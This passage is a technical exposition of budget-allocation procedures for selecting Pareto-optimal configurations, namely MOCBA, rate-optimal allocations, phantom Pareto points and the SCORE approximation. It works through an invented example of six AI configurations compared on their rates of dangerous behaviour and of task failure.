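The index only approximates the probability it is meant to measure, because multiplying the terms treats each rival's chance of dominating $i$ as independent of the others', although all the comparisons use the same scores for $i$. If D's true risk rate is lower than its estimate, for example, B, C and E are all less likely to dominate it. The product is therefore too low. For D it is 0.04, while the probability with the dependence included is about 0.07. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues use a product of this kind as a *lower* bound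 on the probability of a false inclusion. This makes $ae_1$ an approximation, not a guaranteed upper bound. In the example, the corrected probabilities for D and E add up to about 0.6 instead of 0.55. The error makes $ae_2$ conservative, since an index that is too low makes $1-\psi_i$ too high.

Zhao and colleagues also give an upper bound on the probability that the whole set is wrong. They multiply the probability of the most likely error by a count of possible errors. With six candidates, four of them in the set, the count is 22, and after 200 runs the bound is about 12.5. This is uninformative, because a probability can't exceed 1. Such bounds are useful for studying how quickly the probability of error falls as the budget grows, because a constant factor of 22 doesn't change the decay rate.

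The set chosen by the index can differ from the one found by sorting the observed rates. To keep both error measures small, one rule in the 2006 paper selects every configuration with an index of at least 0.5. In the table, that rule would select E, whose index is 0.52, although C beats it on both observed rates. C's lead is so small that E is still more likely than not to belong to the Pareto set.

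### "Type I" and "Type II" are not reliable names

Many papers call the two errors Type I and Type II, but which error gets which label varies. Lee and colleagues, in their 2005 and 2006 papers, call false exclusion Type I and false inclusion Type II, as do Zhao and colleagues in 2022. Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues report that a 2010 book by Chen and Lee uses the same labels.

However, Applegate and colleagues report that *Finding the non-dominated Pareto set for multi-objective simulation models* (Lee, Chew and colleagues, 2010) uses the opposite numbering, with Type I for inclusion and Type II for exclusion. A 2007 conference paper by three of the 2010 paper's authors describes the version submitted to the journal as using Type I for exclusion and Type II for inclusion. The numbering may have changed before publication, or Applegate and colleagues may have swapped it. The 2010 paper's abstract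 describes both errors without numbering them. Because a 1% limit on "Type I" error could apply to either error, readers should check a paper's definition before using its limit.

### Counting errors and measuring them

The misclassification probability counts a set with one small mistake and a set with four large ones as equally wrong. The expected number of errors distinguishes between them. In the example, it is about 1.2 errors per estimated set, the sum of the table's last column.

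As the budget grows, the choice between these two measures makes little difference to the allocation. If $M$ is the number of misclassified configurations out of $r$, then

$$P(M\ge1)\ \le\ E[M]\ \le\ r\,P(M\ge1),$$

so both measures shrink at the same exponential rate. Feldman and Hunter cite a proof by Hunter and McClosky that the best allocations are also the same in the limit when the estimates of the objectives are independent, and they expect a similar result when the estimates are correlated.

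Neither measure reflects how bad an error is. For a single objective, *opportunity cost* measures this as the difference between the true scores of the best candidate and the selected one. Lee, Chew and Teng (2007), in *Finding the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Simulation Models*, extend the idea to Pareto sets by measuring how far a misclassified candidate's true scores would have to change for its classification to be right.

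For a dominated configuration that the evaluator kept, the reference is the dominating rival whose smallest margin on any objective is largest. The loss is the sum of the differences from that rival. For a configuration that the evaluator wrongly omitted, the reference is the rival that could dominate it after the smallest change, and the loss is the sum of only the differences on objectives where the omitted configuration is better. The paper first rescales each objective so that the best candidate scores 0 and the worst scores 1, which makes objectives in different units comparable.

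In the example, risk rates range from 0.02 to 0.25 and failure rates from 0.18 to 0.40. Keeping E therefore costs

$$\frac{0.01}{0.23}+\frac{0.02}{0.22}\approx0.13,$$

while keeping D costs 0.35. Omitting F costs $0.02/0.22\approx0.09$, since a failure rate only 0.02 higher would make C dominate it. Omitting A costs 0.17.

Because the true scores are unknown, the procedure works with expected costs. If the difference between two scores has a normal distribution with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its expected positive part is

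$$\sigma\,\varphi(\delta/\sigma)+\delta\,\Phi(\delta/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. This is greater than zero even when $\delta$ is negative, because the observed order might be wrong. For a kept configuration, the procedure multiplies the expected difference on each objective by the probability that the rival is also ahead on the others, because domination requires all of them.

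Lee and colleagues tested this on 25 simulated designs with three objectives, where five of the designs belonged to the Pareto set. Their procedure needed 1,400 runs to identify the whole set correctly 99% of the time, while equal allocation needed 6,860. For 80% accuracy, they needed 590 and 2,400 runs. Equal allocation had a fairly low opportunity cost from designs it omitted but a very high one from dominated designs it kept. The results show the advantage of adaptive allocation, but the test didn't include a procedure based on error probabilities, so it doesn't show whether opportunity cost is a better criterion.

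Ondes and Hunter (2025), in *Global Multi-Objective Simulation Optimization*, use distances instead of sums. They study problems with a continuous range of candidates, where an exactly correct set is too much to ask. One distance measures how much of the true trade-off curve the selected candidates fail to cover, and the other how far selected candidates lie behind it. The larger of the two is the overall error. With their default way of measuring distance, omitting F is an error of 0.02 and keeping E an error of 0.01. (Hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a set dominates, is another way to measure the size of an error.)

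### What the errors cost when one objective is risk

All these measures treat risk like any other score. In the rescaled opportunity cost, one percentage point of risk counts about as much as one of failure only because the two ranges are almost equal. If the developer removed F from the list, the risk range would shrink to 0.10 and the failure range to 0.20, so a point of risk would count twice as much as a point of failure. The opportunity cost of keeping E would then rise from 0.13 to 0.20, even though E and C had not changed.

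Choosing the exchange rate deliberately would be better. If a developer regards one point of risk as five times as bad as one point of failure, the loss from keeping E is $5\times0.01+0.02=0.07$ in units of failure rate. The loss is 0.02 from omitting F and 0.20 from omitting A.

How much a false exclusion matters depends on which option is excluded. If A is wrongly excluded, a developer who wants the lowest risk would choose B, which has three times A's risk rate. Wrongly excluding F matters less, because many developers would prefer C anyway. A misclassification probability counts both errors equally.

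A false inclusion does harm only if the developer chooses that configuration. Choosing E over C adds one dangerous action per hundred uses like those in the risk test. Choosing D over B doubles the risk rate and makes the system less useful. The reported score may be the more serious problem, since a dominated configuration often gets into the set because its risk estimate is too low.

### Why selected configurations look better than they are

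If 20 configurations all have a true risk rate of 0.10, the lowest observed rate after 200 runs of each will average about 0.06. The evaluator notices the configuration with that rate because its runs were lucky, even though it is no safer than the others. With 2,000 runs of each, the lowest rate would average about 0.09, so more data reduces the bias without removing it.

Selection by Pareto dominance has the same effect. With 200 runs on each test, E's observed rates average 0.11 for risk and 0.22 for failure over all possible outcomes, which are its true rates. But in the outcomes where C does not exclude E, E's averages are about 0.103 and 0.212, while C's average risk rate is about 0.107, higher than its true 0.10. So in those outcomes, the reported scores on average make E look safer than C, although C is safer.

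Adaptive allocation makes some of these errors persist. When a procedure gives few further runs to configurations with poor early results, an estimate that was poor by chance is unlikely to be corrected. Promising configurations get more runs, which bring their estimates closer to the true rates, but the final selection still favours those whose remaining errors make them look better than they are.

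Ondes and Hunter avoid the bias in their error measure by judging selected candidates on their true scores rather than the observed scores that led to their selection. Outside a simulation, an evaluator can't do this, but can set aside part of the budget, select the configurations with the rest, and then estimate their risk rates from fresh runs alone. Those runs played no part in the selection, so luck during selection can't bias the estimates.

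With 1,000 fresh risk runs, the standard error of E's risk rate would be about 0.01. That is too large to distinguish E from C, but the runs would give an unbiased estimate of E's risk, which matters more when a developer has to compare that risk with a safety limit. The estimate should exclude the selection runs, even though including them would make it look more precise. If the developer uses the fresh results to pick the configuration with the lowest risk, the estimate for that configuration is biased again, though usually less because fewer candidates are left.

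## Multi-objective optimal computing budget allocation (MOCBA), step by step

In the invented example, most of the errors after 200 runs on each test come from two configurations, E and F. Additional runs should therefore favor these two, and multi-objective optimal computing budget allocation (MOCBA) gives a formula for how much. Lee, Chew and Teng developed MOCBA with Goldsman between 2004 and 2010, and Applegate and colleagues call it arguably the most popular procedure in multi-objective ranking and selection.

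### The rule for one objective

MOCBA extends OCBA, the single-objective rule that gives each apparently inferior candidate $i$ a number of runs $N_i$ proportional to $(\sigma_i/d_i)^2$, where $d_i$ is its distance from the apparent best. The apparent best, $b$, takes part in every comparison, so OCBA gives it

$$N_b=\sigma_b\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq b}\frac{N_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

If nine rivals are equally far behind and all results have the same variance, the best candidate gets three times as many runs as each rival. If risk were the only objective in the example, B would get about 36% of the runs, A 23% and F under 4%.

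### The 2004 version: the size of the Pareto set is known

The procedure that Lee and colleagues published in 2004 assumes that the evaluator knows $K$, the number of configurations in the Pareto set, but not which ones they are. For each configuration it adds up the probabilities that the others dominate it:

$$s_i=\sum_{j\neq i}P(j\text{ dominates }i).$$

The $K$ configurations with the lowest sums form the estimated Pareto set. The procedure stops when all $K$ sums are below a chosen limit, or when the runs are used up.

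If the evaluator knows $K$, the number of configurations in the set, it only has to identify the members, without separately showing that the others are dominated. For example, if $K = 4$ and the evaluator is nearly certain that A, B, C and F are in the set, it can be nearly certain that D and E are outside it, and it needs no further runs to show that C dominates E.

Until the sums are low enough, the procedure allocates one small batch of $m$ runs at a time. For each configuration $d$, it predicts how far the sums of the selected configurations would fall if $d$ received the batch. The results of future runs are unknown, so the calculation keeps every average fixed and only reduces the variance for $d$, from $\sigma^2/N_d$ to $\sigma^2/(N_d+m)$. The configuration with the largest predicted fall gets the batch, or several of the leading ones share it in proportion to their predicted falls.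 The method is greedy because it plans only the next batch.

MOCBA assumes that every run produces all the scores, so the example counts one risk run and one usefulness run as a pair. Suppose again that after 200 pairs per configuration, the observed rates equal the true ones. F's sum is then about 0.47 and E's about 0.52, so with $K=4$ the procedure selects the right set, but by a small margin. The next batch of 20 pairs goes to C because that would lower the total for the selected configurations the most, by about 0.015, compared with 0.014 for B, 0.012 for E, 0.011 for F and 0.002 for A or D.

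B ranks above E and F, even though the evaluator would misclassify B only about 10% of the time, because the ranking depends on the predicted effect of a small batch of runs. A small batch changes the probability of two configurations' order most when they differ on a score by about one standard error. Near a tie, it hardly changes that probability, because 20 runs are too few to show which configuration is better. A greedy rule can therefore keep skipping a close comparison that would need hundreds of runs.

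### The five-design experiment

Lee and colleagues tried this version on the five designs from the first section. Lower scores are better, and every score had a standard deviation of 9. Designs 0 and 1 make up the Pareto set.

| Design | True mean scores | Best fixed allocation | Uniform allocation | Sequential procedure (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16, 44, 56 | 105 | 110 | 88 |
| 1 | 17, 40, 64 | 142 | 110 | 110 |
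| 2 | 18, 45, 65 | 40 | 110 | 22 |
| 3 | 19, 42, 66 | 78 | 110 | 48 |
| 4 | 20, 43, 67 | 35 | 110 | 29 |
| Total | | 400 | 550 | 297 |

The best fixed allocation divides 400 runs to minimize the larger of the two Pareto designs' sums, which comes to 0.00056. The uniform allocation reaches the same value, and the sequential procedure used 0.00056 as its stopping limit.

In the best allocation, designs 0 and 1 together get 62% of the runs, and design 3 gets about twice as many as design 2 or 4. Design 1 beats design 3 by only 2 on each objective. With 142 runs of design 1 and 78 of design 3, that gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so design 3 has a probability of about 0.06 of being better on any one objective. It would have to be better on all three, and the probability of that is about 0.0002. Design 2 is even closer to design 1 on two objectives, but it trails by 5 on the third, so it takes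 fewer runs to rule out.

The sequential procedure added five runs at a time, always to a single design. Luck probably helped keep its average total low, but its average shares were close to those in the best allocation. Design 1, for example, received 37% of the runs, compared with 35.5% in the best allocation. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the procedure is effective. But the shares varied a lot between repetitions. In one of the 20, design 4 received 92 of 342 runs, more than any other design, even though two designs dominate it.

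In the second test, with 25 designs, every design started with 15 runs, and most of the later runs went to the five Pareto designs and those just behind them. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the selected set was correct in either test, though they knew the true scores and could have counted. The results therefore show how quickly the procedure meets its own stopping rule, but not how accurate it is when it stops.

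### The later version: two rules for two groups

An evaluator of real configurations doesn't know $K$, and the later papers don't assume it is known. They replace the sum with the product index $\psi_i$ and measure the quality of a selected set $S$ by the error measures $ae_1$ (for omitted configurations) and $ae_2$ (for included ones). They also replace the greedy look-ahead with formulas for dividing the whole budget. According to the abstract of the 2010 paper, Lee and colleagues derived these formulas by Lagrangian relaxation, a technique for optimizing under a constraint, on the assumption that the budget is arbitrarily large. The version below is the one Lee and colleagues set out in 2006.

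MOCBA reduces the analysis of each configuration $i$ to a single comparison. It first finds $j_i$, the rival most likely to dominate $i$, and then the objective on which $j_i$ is least likely to be better than $i$. For E, the rival is C, which is better on risk with probability 0.63 and on failure with probability 0.69. C must be better on both to dominate E, so the comparison is on risk, where C is less likely to be better.

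Each configuration *outside* the selected set gets a weight of

$$w_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_{j_i}^2/\rho_i}{\delta_i^2},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two averages on the chosen objective, the variances are for that objective, and $\rho_i$ is the number of runs $j_i$ has had so far divided by the number $i$ has had.

The weight $w_i$ is a variance divided by a squared difference, so halving the difference quadruples the weight. If $i$ has $N_i$ runs and its rival has $\rho_iN_i$, the variance of the difference between their averages is $(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_{j_i}^2/\rho_i)/N_i$. Making $N_i$ proportional to $w_i$ therefore puts every pair the same number of standard errors apart.

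Each configuration $d$ *inside* the selected set gets

$$w_d=\sqrt{\sum_{i\in\Omega_d}\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_i^2}\,w_i^2},$$

where $\Omega_d$ contains the outside configurations whose likeliest dominator is $d$, and each pair of variances is for the objective on which $d$ and $i$ are compared. This is OCBA's rule for the best candidate, applied separately to each member of the set and the configurations it is supposed to exclude. An extra run of $d$ helps with all of those comparisons at once, and the square root sets the point at which it is worth as much as an extra run of one of the others. If $\Omega_d$ is empty, the weight is zero.

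Each candidate's share of the budget is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With only one objective, the set contains only the best candidate, which is the rival of every other candidate, so the two rules become OCBA except for the term $\sigma_{j_i}^2/\rho_i$. That term is small if the best candidate has had many more runs than the others.

### The algorithm

The evaluator chooses a pilot size, a batch size $\Delta$, a cap on how many runs one configuration can receive per round, and an error limit $\varepsilon$. Then:

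1. Give every configuration the pilot runs, and compute the averages and sample variances.
2. Compute $\psi_i$ for every configuration, select those with $\psi_i\ge0.5$, and compute $ae_1$ and $ae_2$.
3. If $ae_1<ae_2$, shrink the selected set. Starting from the highest index, keep adding configurations only while the total of $1-\psi_i$ is at most $ae_1$.
4. Stop if $ae_1$ and $ae_2$ are both below $\varepsilon$, and report the selected set.
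5. Otherwise, raise the total number of runs by $\Delta$ and use the two rules to work out each configuration's target.
6. Give each configuration below its target the missing runs, up to the cap. Update the averages and variances, and return to step 2.

When $ae_2$ is the larger error, the main doubt is whether some of the selected configurations belong in the set. Step 3 moves the doubtful ones outside the set so that each gets its own weight, based on the comparison with the rival most likely to dominate it. The smaller set is only for allocating runs and would make a poor answer, so an implementation should test and report the set from step 2. Following the steps in the 2006 paper literally would mean reporting the smaller set.

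Lee and colleagues designed this version for use within searches that have too many candidates to list, such as all the ways to distribute spare aircraft parts among airports. During the search, they run MOCBA with loose limits just to rank the current candidates, then apply strict limits to the remaining candidates at the end. In the spare-parts problem, the selected set improved a great deal over the first 100 rounds of search and little over the next 100. The published results don't compare this with the same search under equal allocation, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from MOCBA.

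### One update of the six configurations

After 200 pairs of runs per configuration, with observed rates equal to the true ones, the indexes are 0.98 for A, 0.89 for B, 0.86 for C, 0.04 for D, 0.52 for E and 0.58 for F. Step 2 selects everything except D. That makes $ae_1=0.04$ and $ae_2=1.17$, so step 3 shrinks the set. A contributes 0.02 to the total, within the limit of 0.04, but B would add 0.11, so only A stays in the set.

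Suppose the batch is 600 pairs and the cap is 300. The total rises from 1,200 to 1,800, and the rules give these targets:

| Configuration | Likeliest dominator | Objective compared | Gap | Share | Target | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | not used | not used | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B | C | risk | 0.04 | 2% | 41 | 0 |
| C | E | failure | 0.02 | 20% | 368 | 168 |
| D | C | risk | 0.02 | 12% | 217 | 17 |
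| E | C | risk | 0.01 | 46% | 834 | 300 (cap) |
| F | C | failure | 0.02 | 19% | 341 | 141 |

E, C and F get nearly all the new runs. A and B get none because they have already had more runs than their targets. Those extra runs can't be reallocated, so the batch comes to 626 pairs instead of 600.

This allocation raises the probability that C beats E on both observed rates from 0.43 to 0.52, while splitting the same number of new runs equally would raise it to 0.48. It lowers the probability that C wrongly appears to dominate F from 0.305 to 0.25, compared with 0.265 under the equal split. These gains are modest, and the calculation favors this allocation by starting from estimates that were exactly right. If the first 200 runs showed C well ahead of E, an evaluator would give E far fewer runs, even though C's lead might be due to chance.

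MOCBA gives the largest share of the budget to the closest comparison, whether or not the result matters. If E's observed risk rate were 0.101 instead of 0.11, the rules would assign E about 99% of the budget. The cap slows this down but doesn't redirect the runs to more useful comparisons, since all the other configurations would already be above their targets. A variant by Teng, Lee and Chew, which Applegate and colleagues cite, adds an indifference zone to MOCBA so that runs no longer go to resolving differences too small to matter.

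### Where the assumptions fail

MOCBA multiplies the probabilities for the separate objectives, which is correct only if their errors are independent. The errors are independent when risk and usefulness come from separate tests, but may not be when one run gives both scores. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the probability that C beats E on both observed rates would be about 0.56 instead of 0.43, because an error in C's favor on one score would usually come with an error in its favor on the other.

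In practice, ignoring correlation between the objectives seems to do little harm to the allocation. Applegate and colleagues ran MOCBA and several competitors 10,000 times on a problem from the 2010 paper with three objectives and 25 designs, five of them Pareto-optimal. Changing the correlation between objectives from −0.4 to 0 to 0.8 had only a minor effect on how often the selected set was wrong. MOCBA did slightly worse than the procedures they propose, which can account for correlation. But a simplified version that ignores correlation did nearly as well as the full one and slightly better than MOCBA, so correlation probably doesn't explain MOCBA's small deficit.

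When failure and usefulness are measured by separate tests, the evaluator needs two run counts per configuration, one for each test, but MOCBA produces only one. C is already ahead of D on failure with probability 0.99, so the usefulness runs in D's new pairs are nearly worthless.

The assumption of *normal noise with known variance* is a bigger problem for pass-or-fail results. MOCBA uses the sample variance as if it were the true one. Even with normal scores, a pilot of five runs (the number Applegate and colleagues used, to match the 2010 paper) gives a sample variance less than a quarter of the true value about 9% of the time. MOCBA then treats that configuration's score as far more precise than it is.

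When results are pass-or-fail, a configuration that shows no dangerous behavior in its pilot runs has an estimated risk rate of zero and an estimated variance of zero, so the formulas treat its risk as known exactly. With 50 pilot runs, this would happen to A about 36% of the time. With five, it would happen about 24% of the time even to F, whose true risk rate is 0.25. F would then look perfectly safe and the rules would assign it few further runs, which is close to the worst mistake a procedure could make in a test of dangerous capabilities.

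Ties are also a problem, because the formula for E's weight divides by the gap $\delta_i$, which is zero when C and E have the same number of dangerous runs. After 200 risk runs each, this would happen about 6% of the time. Normally distributed scores practically never tie, so this problem didn't arise in the original papers. An evaluator could set a minimum gap and start every variance estimate from a small positive value, or use a procedure designed for pass-or-fail results, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues.

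*Pareto Set Selection for Multiobjective Stochastic Simulation Model* (2020) instead uses a statistical hypothesis test to judge how uncertain each design's classification is, and gives more runs to the uncertain ones. The paper claims better efficiency than existing algorithms and high robustness to noise, based on several experiments and one practical case.

### One error at a time

The best allocation controls false exclusions and false inclusions together. According to Applegate and colleagues, MOCBA uses a rule of thumb to pick one of these two errors, then allocates the next runs to control only that one.

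Suppose new results lower E's index to 0.45 and raise F's to 0.75, and the remaining doubts about A, B and C add up to 0.15. Then $ae_1$ is 0.49 and $ae_2$ is 0.40. Because $ae_1$ is now larger, step 3 doesn't apply, and the selected set remains A, B, C and F. Only D and E are outside it, and C is the most likely to dominate both, so C, D and E share all the runs. F gets none in that round, although there is still about a one-in-four chance that it doesn't belong in the set.

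F will get more samples when $ae_2$ is again the larger error. Switching between the two errors this way gives a reasonable allocation on average, but not the best one. In the 25-design problem, MOCBA was slightly better than the procedures of Applegate and colleagues at avoiding false exclusions. However, it made more false inclusions, at least when the correlation was zero or negative, and returned the wrong set more often overall. On a larger problem with 500 designs and four objectives, it did nearly as well as the only competitor that was practical to run.

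Applegate and colleagues continued the 25-design problem to as many as 75,000 runs and tracked the decay rate that each procedure's division of the runs would give. MOCBA did well at first, but the switching eventually caused its allocation to drift away from the best one and become worse than equal allocation.

They believe the cause is rounding. After enough runs, both error bounds are so small that the computer stores them as zero, and MOCBA can no longer compare them. Their implementation then defaults to controlling false exclusions only, which is the wrong choice on this problem. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds $1-10^{-17}$ to 1, so an index calculated in the usual way becomes exactly 0 or 1 once every deciding comparison is a little over eight standard errors wide. Working with the logarithms of the probabilities would greatly delay the problem.

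By the time this happened, MOCBA's probability of selecting the wrong set was already close to zero, so an evaluator who used the stopping test with a limit of, say, 1% would have finished much earlier. In the invented example, C's lead over E on risk would reach eight standard errors only after roughly 120,000 pairs of runs for each of the two, more than any evaluator of dangerous capabilities could carry out.

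## Allocations that make the misclassification probability fall fastest

MOCBA tries to reduce false exclusions in some rounds and false inclusions in others, without looking for the division of runs that is best for both. A second family of procedures looks for the shares of the budget that make the misclassification probability fall fastest as runs accumulate. These ideal shares depend on the true rates, so in practice the evaluator has to estimate the rates and update the shares, as with MOCBA. The ideal shares also give a standard for judging any other allocation.

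### The decay rate of one mistake

Take two configurations $i$ and $j$ that differ by $d$ on one score. As in the last section, each configuration gets its runs in pairs, one risk run and one usefulness run, and $n$ is the total number of pairs. If the two configurations get shares $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$, the difference between their averages has variance $v/n$, where $v=\sigma_i^2/\alpha_i+\sigma_j^2/\alpha_j$. The averages come out in the wrong order only if noise moves this difference by more than $d$, which is $d\sqrt{n/v}$ standard errors. The tail of a normal distribution falls like $e^{-x^2/2}$ at $x$ standard errors, so the chance of a wrong order falls roughly like $e^{-\lambda n}$, with

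$$\lambda=\frac{d^2}{2\left(\sigma_i^2/\alpha_i+\sigma_j^2/\alpha_j\right)}.$$

This is the decay rate of that mistake. Doubling the gap quadruples it, and doubling both shares doubles it.

Under equal allocation, the probability of misordering C and E on risk has a decay rate of about 0.000044, compared with about 0.00091 for B and C. Another 10,000 pairs, spread over all six configurations, would multiply the chance of misordering C and E by about 0.64 and divide the chance of misordering B and C by about 9,000. After enough runs, practically every wrong Pareto set is wrong because of the mistake with the smallest decay rate. The overall misclassification probability therefore decays at that smallest rate, however many mistakes are possible.

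In *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, Glynn and Juneja (2004) applied this reasoning to choosing a single best candidate. Large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies such exponents, covers many distributions besides the normal. When results are normally distributed and the best candidate gets far more runs than each of the others, their allocation reduces to OCBA.

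### Maximizing the smallest rate

Since the slowest-shrinking mistake decides the outcome, the best allocation makes its decay rate as large as possible. Written as an optimization problem, it is

$$\text{maximize } z\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_m(\alpha)\ge z\ \text{ for every possible mistake } m,\qquad \sum_s\alpha_s=1,$$

where $R_m(\alpha)$ is the decay rate of mistake $m$ when the shares are $\alpha$. Moving runs towards the slowest mistake raises its rate and lowers others, until several rates are equal and no further move helps.

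Each $R_m$ is a concave function of the shares, so every local maximum is a global one and a standard solver can find it. If a configuration's share were zero, $z$ would be zero, because that configuration's averages would never become more accurate. The best allocation therefore gives every configuration a positive share, even one that looks easy to classify.

Listing the possible mistakes is the hard part, because a false inclusion involves every member of the Pareto set, whereas a false exclusion involves only one pair of configurations. The comparisons in a false inclusion also depend on each other, since they all use the same scores for the dominated configuration.

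### Phantom Pareto points

With two objectives, Feldman and Hunter avoid this difficulty by using fictitious points. If risk is on the horizontal axis and failure on the vertical axis, the Pareto configurations form a descending staircase, and a dominated configuration lies above and to the right of it. To enter the estimated set, a dominated configuration has to appear below and to the left of one of the staircase's inner corners, which are the *phantom Pareto points*.

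When the Pareto configurations are sorted by risk rate, each adjacent pair gives one phantom point, which has the risk rate of the later configuration and the failure rate of the earlier one. Two more phantom points lie at the ends of the staircase, each with only one finite coordinate, so $p$ Pareto configurations give $p+1$ phantom points.

| Phantom point (risk, failure) | Source of its coordinates | Error that E needs | Error that D needs |
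|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, no limit) | A's risk | 0.09 on risk | 0.10 on risk |
| (0.06, 0.40) | B's risk, A's failure | 0.05 on risk | 0.06 on risk |
| (0.10, 0.28) | C's risk, B's failure | 0.01 on risk | 0.02 on risk and 0.02 on failure |
| (0.25, 0.20) | F's risk, C's failure | 0.02 on failure | 0.10 on failure |
| (no limit, 0.18) | F's failure | 0.04 on failure | 0.12 on failure |

The third point is the easiest for both D and E. E's failure rate of 0.22 is already below 0.28, so a risk error of 0.01 is enough for E to be wrongly included. D would be wrongly included only if its estimated risk and failure rate were both 0.02 too low.

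The phantom points replace one complicated event with a list of simple ones. Without them, D could beat each of four Pareto configurations on either of two scores, which gives 16 combinations. With them, there are five cases, and each involves at most two rivals. If the scores are independent, the decay rate for a dominated configuration $j$ and a phantom point made from configurations $a$ (risk) and $b$ (failure) is

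$$R=\frac{(g_1(j)-g_1(a))_+^2}{2\left(\sigma_{1j}^2/\alpha_j+\sigma_{1a}^2/\alpha_a\right)}+\frac{(g_2(j)-g_2(b))_+^2}{2\left(\sigma_{2j}^2/\alpha_j+\sigma_{2b}^2/\alpha_b\right)}.$$

The subscript $+$ means that a negative difference counts as zero, since $j$ needs no luck on a score where it is already ahead.

Noise also moves the staircase, and the Pareto configurations could come out in a different order from the true one. Feldman and Hunter prove that with two objectives this doesn't affect the decay rate. If B and C swap places on risk but not on failure, one of them appears to dominate the other, which is a false exclusion and already counted. The exact decay rate of the misclassification probability is therefore the smallest rate over all false exclusions among Pareto configurations and all pairings of a dominated configuration with a phantom point. The six configurations give 12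 false-exclusion rates and 10 phantom-point rates.

### The best allocation for the six configurations

The table gives the solution to this problem for the invented example. The calculation treats the pass-or-fail results as normally distributed with the correct variances, and the two scores as independent. The SCORE column comes from a faster approximation, explained below.

| Configuration | Equal allocation | Best allocation | SCORE |
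|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| B | 16.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| C | 16.7% | 41% | 42% |
| D | 16.7% | 6% | 7% |
| E | 16.7% | 41% | 39% |
| F | 16.7% | 10% | 10% |
| Decay rate | 0.000044 | 0.000109 | 0.000108 |

C and E get most of the runs because their risk rates are so close. F gets 10% because C could falsely appear to dominate it, which would exclude F from the Pareto set. D gets 6% because it could be wrongly included. A and B need very few runs.

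The best decay rate is about 2.5 times the rate under equal allocation. An evaluator would need about 25,000 pairs with the best shares, or 61,000 with equal shares, to reduce the chance that E beats C on risk to 1%. C and E each get about 10,200 pairs in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from the other four configurations.

At practical budgets, the advantage is much smaller. Suppose each configuration has had 200 pairs and the evaluator can run 600 more. To follow the best shares, the evaluator would give all of them to C and E. The probability that C beats E on both observed rates would then rise from 0.43 to 0.54, compared with 0.48 if the new pairs were split equally. The chance that C wrongly appears to dominate F would be about 0.27 either way.

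Decay rates describe how the misclassification probability behaves as the budget grows without limit, and a budget that leaves this probability near one half is far from that regime. In *Finite Budget Allocation Improvement in Ranking and Selection*, Shi, Peng and Tuffin approximate the probability of a correct selection more closely than its decay rate does, and they use this approximation to build a new allocation rule for limited budgets.

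The guarantee also applies to an allocation fixed in advance. *Balancing Optimal Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (Chen and Ryzhov, 2019) describes large deviations guarantees as very strong for static allocations, but an evaluator who has only estimates can't use such an allocation. Feldman and Hunter's sequential version follows the usual cycle of pilot, estimate and update, but picks the configuration for each new run at random, using the estimated shares as probabilities. A small minimum share keeps any configuration from being dropped permanently after an unlucky start, but Feldman and Hunter's tests set that minimum at one run in 100 million, so a neglected configuration could wait a very long time for another run.

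### Near-ties

The best allocation spends over 80% of the budget on C and E, but these differ by only 0.01 on risk and 0.02 on failure, so a developer might not care which of them ends up in the set. *Multi-Objective Simulation Optimization on Finite Sets* (Feldman, Hunter and Pasupathy, 2015) allows for this with an indifference zone. The evaluator chooses a tolerance for each objective. It is then no longer an error to include a configuration that is within those tolerances of a Pareto configuration, or to exclude a Pareto configuration because one that close wrongly appears to dominate it.

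With a tolerance of 0.02 on both scores, E falls within C's zone. F stays outside it because F's risk rate is much higher than C's, although their failure rates also differ by only 0.02. The hardest comparison is then C against F on failure, and the number of pairs needed to bring the probability of the most likely remaining mistakes down to about 1% drops from 25,000 to about 11,000.

In *Rate-Optimal Budget Allocation for the Probability of Good Selection*, Kim and Eckman (2024) treat the single-objective version, in which any candidate within a given tolerance of the best is acceptable. They too derive the budget shares that make the probability of failure fall fastest. In both cases the evaluator has to choose the tolerance before seeing the results, because a tolerance chosen afterwards could be set wide enough to excuse whatever error the data contain.

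### Why false inclusions take over on long lists

Solving the full problem is slow with hundreds of candidates. To find a shortcut, Feldman and Hunter hold the Pareto set fixed and add more and more dominated configurations, spread fairly evenly behind the staircase.

A run of a Pareto configuration helps to classify every dominated configuration near it, while a run of a dominated configuration helps to classify only that one. Runs of Pareto configurations therefore become more valuable as the number of dominated configurations grows. If that number rises a hundredfold, the best share of runs for each dominated configuration falls to roughly a hundredth of what it was, but the share for each Pareto configuration falls only to about a tenth. Each Pareto configuration then gets so many more runs than each dominated one that the evaluator knows its position almost exactly by comparison. The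 evaluator is then very unlikely to conclude by mistake that one Pareto configuration dominates another, so false inclusions alone determine the best allocation.

If the staircase is effectively known, only the noise in the dominated configuration's own scores matters. Feldman and Hunter define its *score* as

$$S_j=\min_{\ell}\ \frac12\left[\frac{(g_1(j)-x_\ell)_+^2}{\sigma_{1j}^2}+\frac{(g_2(j)-y_\ell)_+^2}{\sigma_{2j}^2}\right],$$

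where $(x_\ell,y_\ell)$ are the phantom points and the two scores are independent. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the squared distance from $j$ to the staircase, measured in standard deviations of a single run. Each dominated configuration gets runs in inverse proportion to its score.

For E, the nearest phantom point gives

$$S_E=\frac{0.01^2}{2\times0.0979}\approx0.00051.$$

For D, it gives

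$$S_D=\frac{0.02^2}{2\times0.1056}+\frac{0.02^2}{2\times0.21}\approx0.00285.$$

E should therefore get about 5.6 times as many runs as D.

In the exact solution, E gets about seven times as many runs. The score treats C's position as known, but in this short list C has no more runs than E, so the noise in C's estimate matters, especially in the closest comparison.

Ignoring false exclusions altogether would reduce the true decay rate much more, to about one-seventh of the best. No dominated configuration is close to A or F, so an allocation based only on false inclusions would give F about 2% of the runs instead of 10%, and A less than 0.1%. A's failure estimate would then be so noisy that A could easily look more useful than B, which would wrongly exclude B.

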